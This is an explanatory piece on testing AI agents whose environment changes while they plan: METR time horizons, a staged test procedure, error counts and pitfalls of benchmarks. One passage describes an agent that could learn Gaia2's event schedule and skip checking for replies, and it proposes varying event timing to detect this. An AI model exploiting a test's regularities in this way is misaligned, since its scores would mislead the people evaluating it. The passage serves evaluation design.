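METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time it takes skilled people. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

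$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should complete half of the two-hour tasks and a third of the four-hour ones.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, so it would be the same whether the agent took 20 minutes or two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and how much faster depends on the model, the task and the company running the model. In a volatile environment, the agent's working time matters more than the person's. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and an agent 20 minutes. At a hazard rate of 0.03 per minute, a plan made at the start has a 55% chance of still holding after 20 minutes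 but only a 3% chance after two hours.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, and their environments usually change only when the agent acts. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can keep a long piece of work coherent, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle work that other people keep changing.

METR's analysis of "messier" tasks comes closer to this question. METR labelled each task on 16 features of real work that benchmarks often leave out, including whether the environment changes on its own. Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length predicted, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. But the analysis combined the features into one score, and few of the tasks had a changing environment, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty came from the environment changing.

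*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the article, the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Deciding whether an old plan is still good enough often takes judgment too, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over fully to replanning.

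Long horizons are hard to measure even in a static world. The task suite that METR (2026) released in January included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had human completion times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

### A test procedure

A designer can find out whether an agent plans to the right depth by testing it in a simulator of its intended work:

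1. Run each task with the clock stopped, to measure the quality of the agent's plans without delay.
2. Start the clock, and vary the rate of change, the noise and the difficulty of the task separately.
3. In each condition, try several limits on deliberation time and several commitment lengths.
4. Compare the agent's own choices with the best fixed setting for that condition.
5. Count the different kinds of error.
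6. Repeat every run and report the spread.

The conditions have to be separate because each cause of failure calls for a different remedy. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the failures of LLM agents, puts unstable servers, changed database layouts and random simulator physics into one category, which would hide which of them caused a failure. For the courier robot, the rate of change could be the number of cancellations per hour, the noise how often its wheels slip, and the difficulty the number of parcels.

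Testing every combination of three levels for each of the three factors, four time limits and four commitment lengths, with 20 runs of each, takes 8,640 runs. The designer can instead start with all three factors at their middle level and change one at a time, which takes 2,240 runs. This misses the effects of changing factors together, so it makes sense to add the fast and difficult condition, where planning is most valuable and delay does most harm.

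The best fixed setting in each condition shows how well the agent could have done if it had known the condition in advance. The designer should also find the single setting that does best across all conditions. If an agent that chooses its own deliberation time can't beat that single setting, the mechanism for choosing isn't worth adding.

When many settings are tested, the one that scores highest will look better than it is. Suppose all 16 combinations of time limit and commitment length succeed 70% of the time. With 20 runs each, the highest observed success rate will average about 87%, so an agent that also succeeds 70% of the time will seem about 17 points worse. The designer can avoid this by using half of the runs to choose a setting and the other half to measure its success rate.

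Overall success doesn't show what went wrong, so the test should also count errors:

| Error | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Needless replan | The agent replaces a plan that would have done at least as well | All replans |
| Missed change | A change makes the plan worse and the agent carries on with it | All changes that made a plan worse |
| Action on stale information | A fact that the action relies on has changed since the agent last observed it | All actions |
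| Irreversible error | The agent does harm that it can't undo | All runs |

To identify needless replans, the designer can save the simulator's state at each replan and run both the old plan and the new one from there. The designer should report needless replans and missed changes together, because an agent can avoid needless replans by never replanning, or miss few changes by replanning at every step. An action based on stale information should count as an error even if it succeeds, because the same action may fail next time. Irreversible errors should be reported separately and measured over many runs, since even if none occur in 50 runs, the true rate could still be about 6%.

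Ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible. Froger and colleagues' checker combines fixed rules with a language model. On 450 runs that people had labelled, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone.

Results vary from run to run because the events differ and because the model gives different answers. Wen and colleagues covered both by running each of eight versions of a game four times. Giving every agent the same versions also prevents any of them from winning just because it met easier events. But repeating a task is less informative than adding a new one. METR found that on tasks that take people about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

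A success rate also needs an interval. An agent that succeeds in 14 of 20 runs has an observed rate of 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, even if the runs are independent.

### An average that hides a failure

The numbers in this table are invented. They show two agents with the same average success in three worlds that differ only in how fast they change:

| | Slow world | Medium world | Fast world | Average |
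|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, success | 95% | 88% | 27% | 70% |
| Agent B, success | 74% | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Best fixed setting, success | 96% | 89% | 71% | 85% |
| Agent A, actions on stale information | 1% | 4% | 38% | 14% |
| Agent B, actions on stale information | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Agent A is almost as good as the best fixed setting in the slow and medium worlds but 44 points worse in the fast one, where more than a third of its actions rely on stale information. It probably thinks for too long or commits to too many steps when the world speeds up. Agent B is only 5 points below the best fixed setting in the fast world but 22 points below it in the slow one, where it could probably score higher by thinking longer.

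The plain average also treats the three worlds as equally common. Suppose a hospital is slow 80% of the time, medium 15% and fast 5%. Agent A then succeeds 91% of the time and Agent B 73%, but 39% of Agent A's failures come in the fast periods. If those periods are the emergencies, the hospital might prefer Agent B, or use Agent A with a strict time limit whenever cancellations start to come quickly.

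### Where such tests mislead

Counting tokens instead of seconds makes a test repeatable, and it works well for comparing designs built on the same model. It is less reliable across models. Wen and colleagues warn that such comparisons may be unfair because models divide text into tokens differently. Token counts also leave out the time an agent spends waiting for tools.

Measuring in seconds has the opposite problem, because the result depends on the hardware. The same agent could pass on one company's servers and fail on another's, so the designer should report the model's speed along with the score. With a simulated clock like Gaia2's, the designer can also repeat the test as if the model ran at half or twice its measured speed, to see how close the agent is to failing.

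Gaia2 is meant for training as well as testing, so an agent could learn the schedule of events in its tasks. For example, if no colleague in the training tasks ever replied within three minutes, the agent could learn to order the cab at once without checking for replies. The test should therefore vary the timing of events and include both runs in which the expected event never happens and kinds of events that were left out of training. If an agent's score drops sharply when an event comes a minute earlier or later, the agent has probably learned the schedule.

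Games are convenient for testing because they have clear scores and the designer can restart them, but their changes are usually visible on the screen. Changes in workplace tasks may be much harder to notice. In one *Async-RBench* task, a subagent reports that a program's tests passed, and then another subagent alters the program. No message marks the report as outdated, so the main agent has to work out that the tests need to run again.

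A designer who has to rely on a game can at least take the hazard rate from the agent's real logs and set the game to match. It is also worth trying a few of the settings on a small set of real tasks, with a person approving anything irreversible. If a commitment length of ten steps does better than two in the game but worse on the real tasks, the designer should trust the result from the real tasks.
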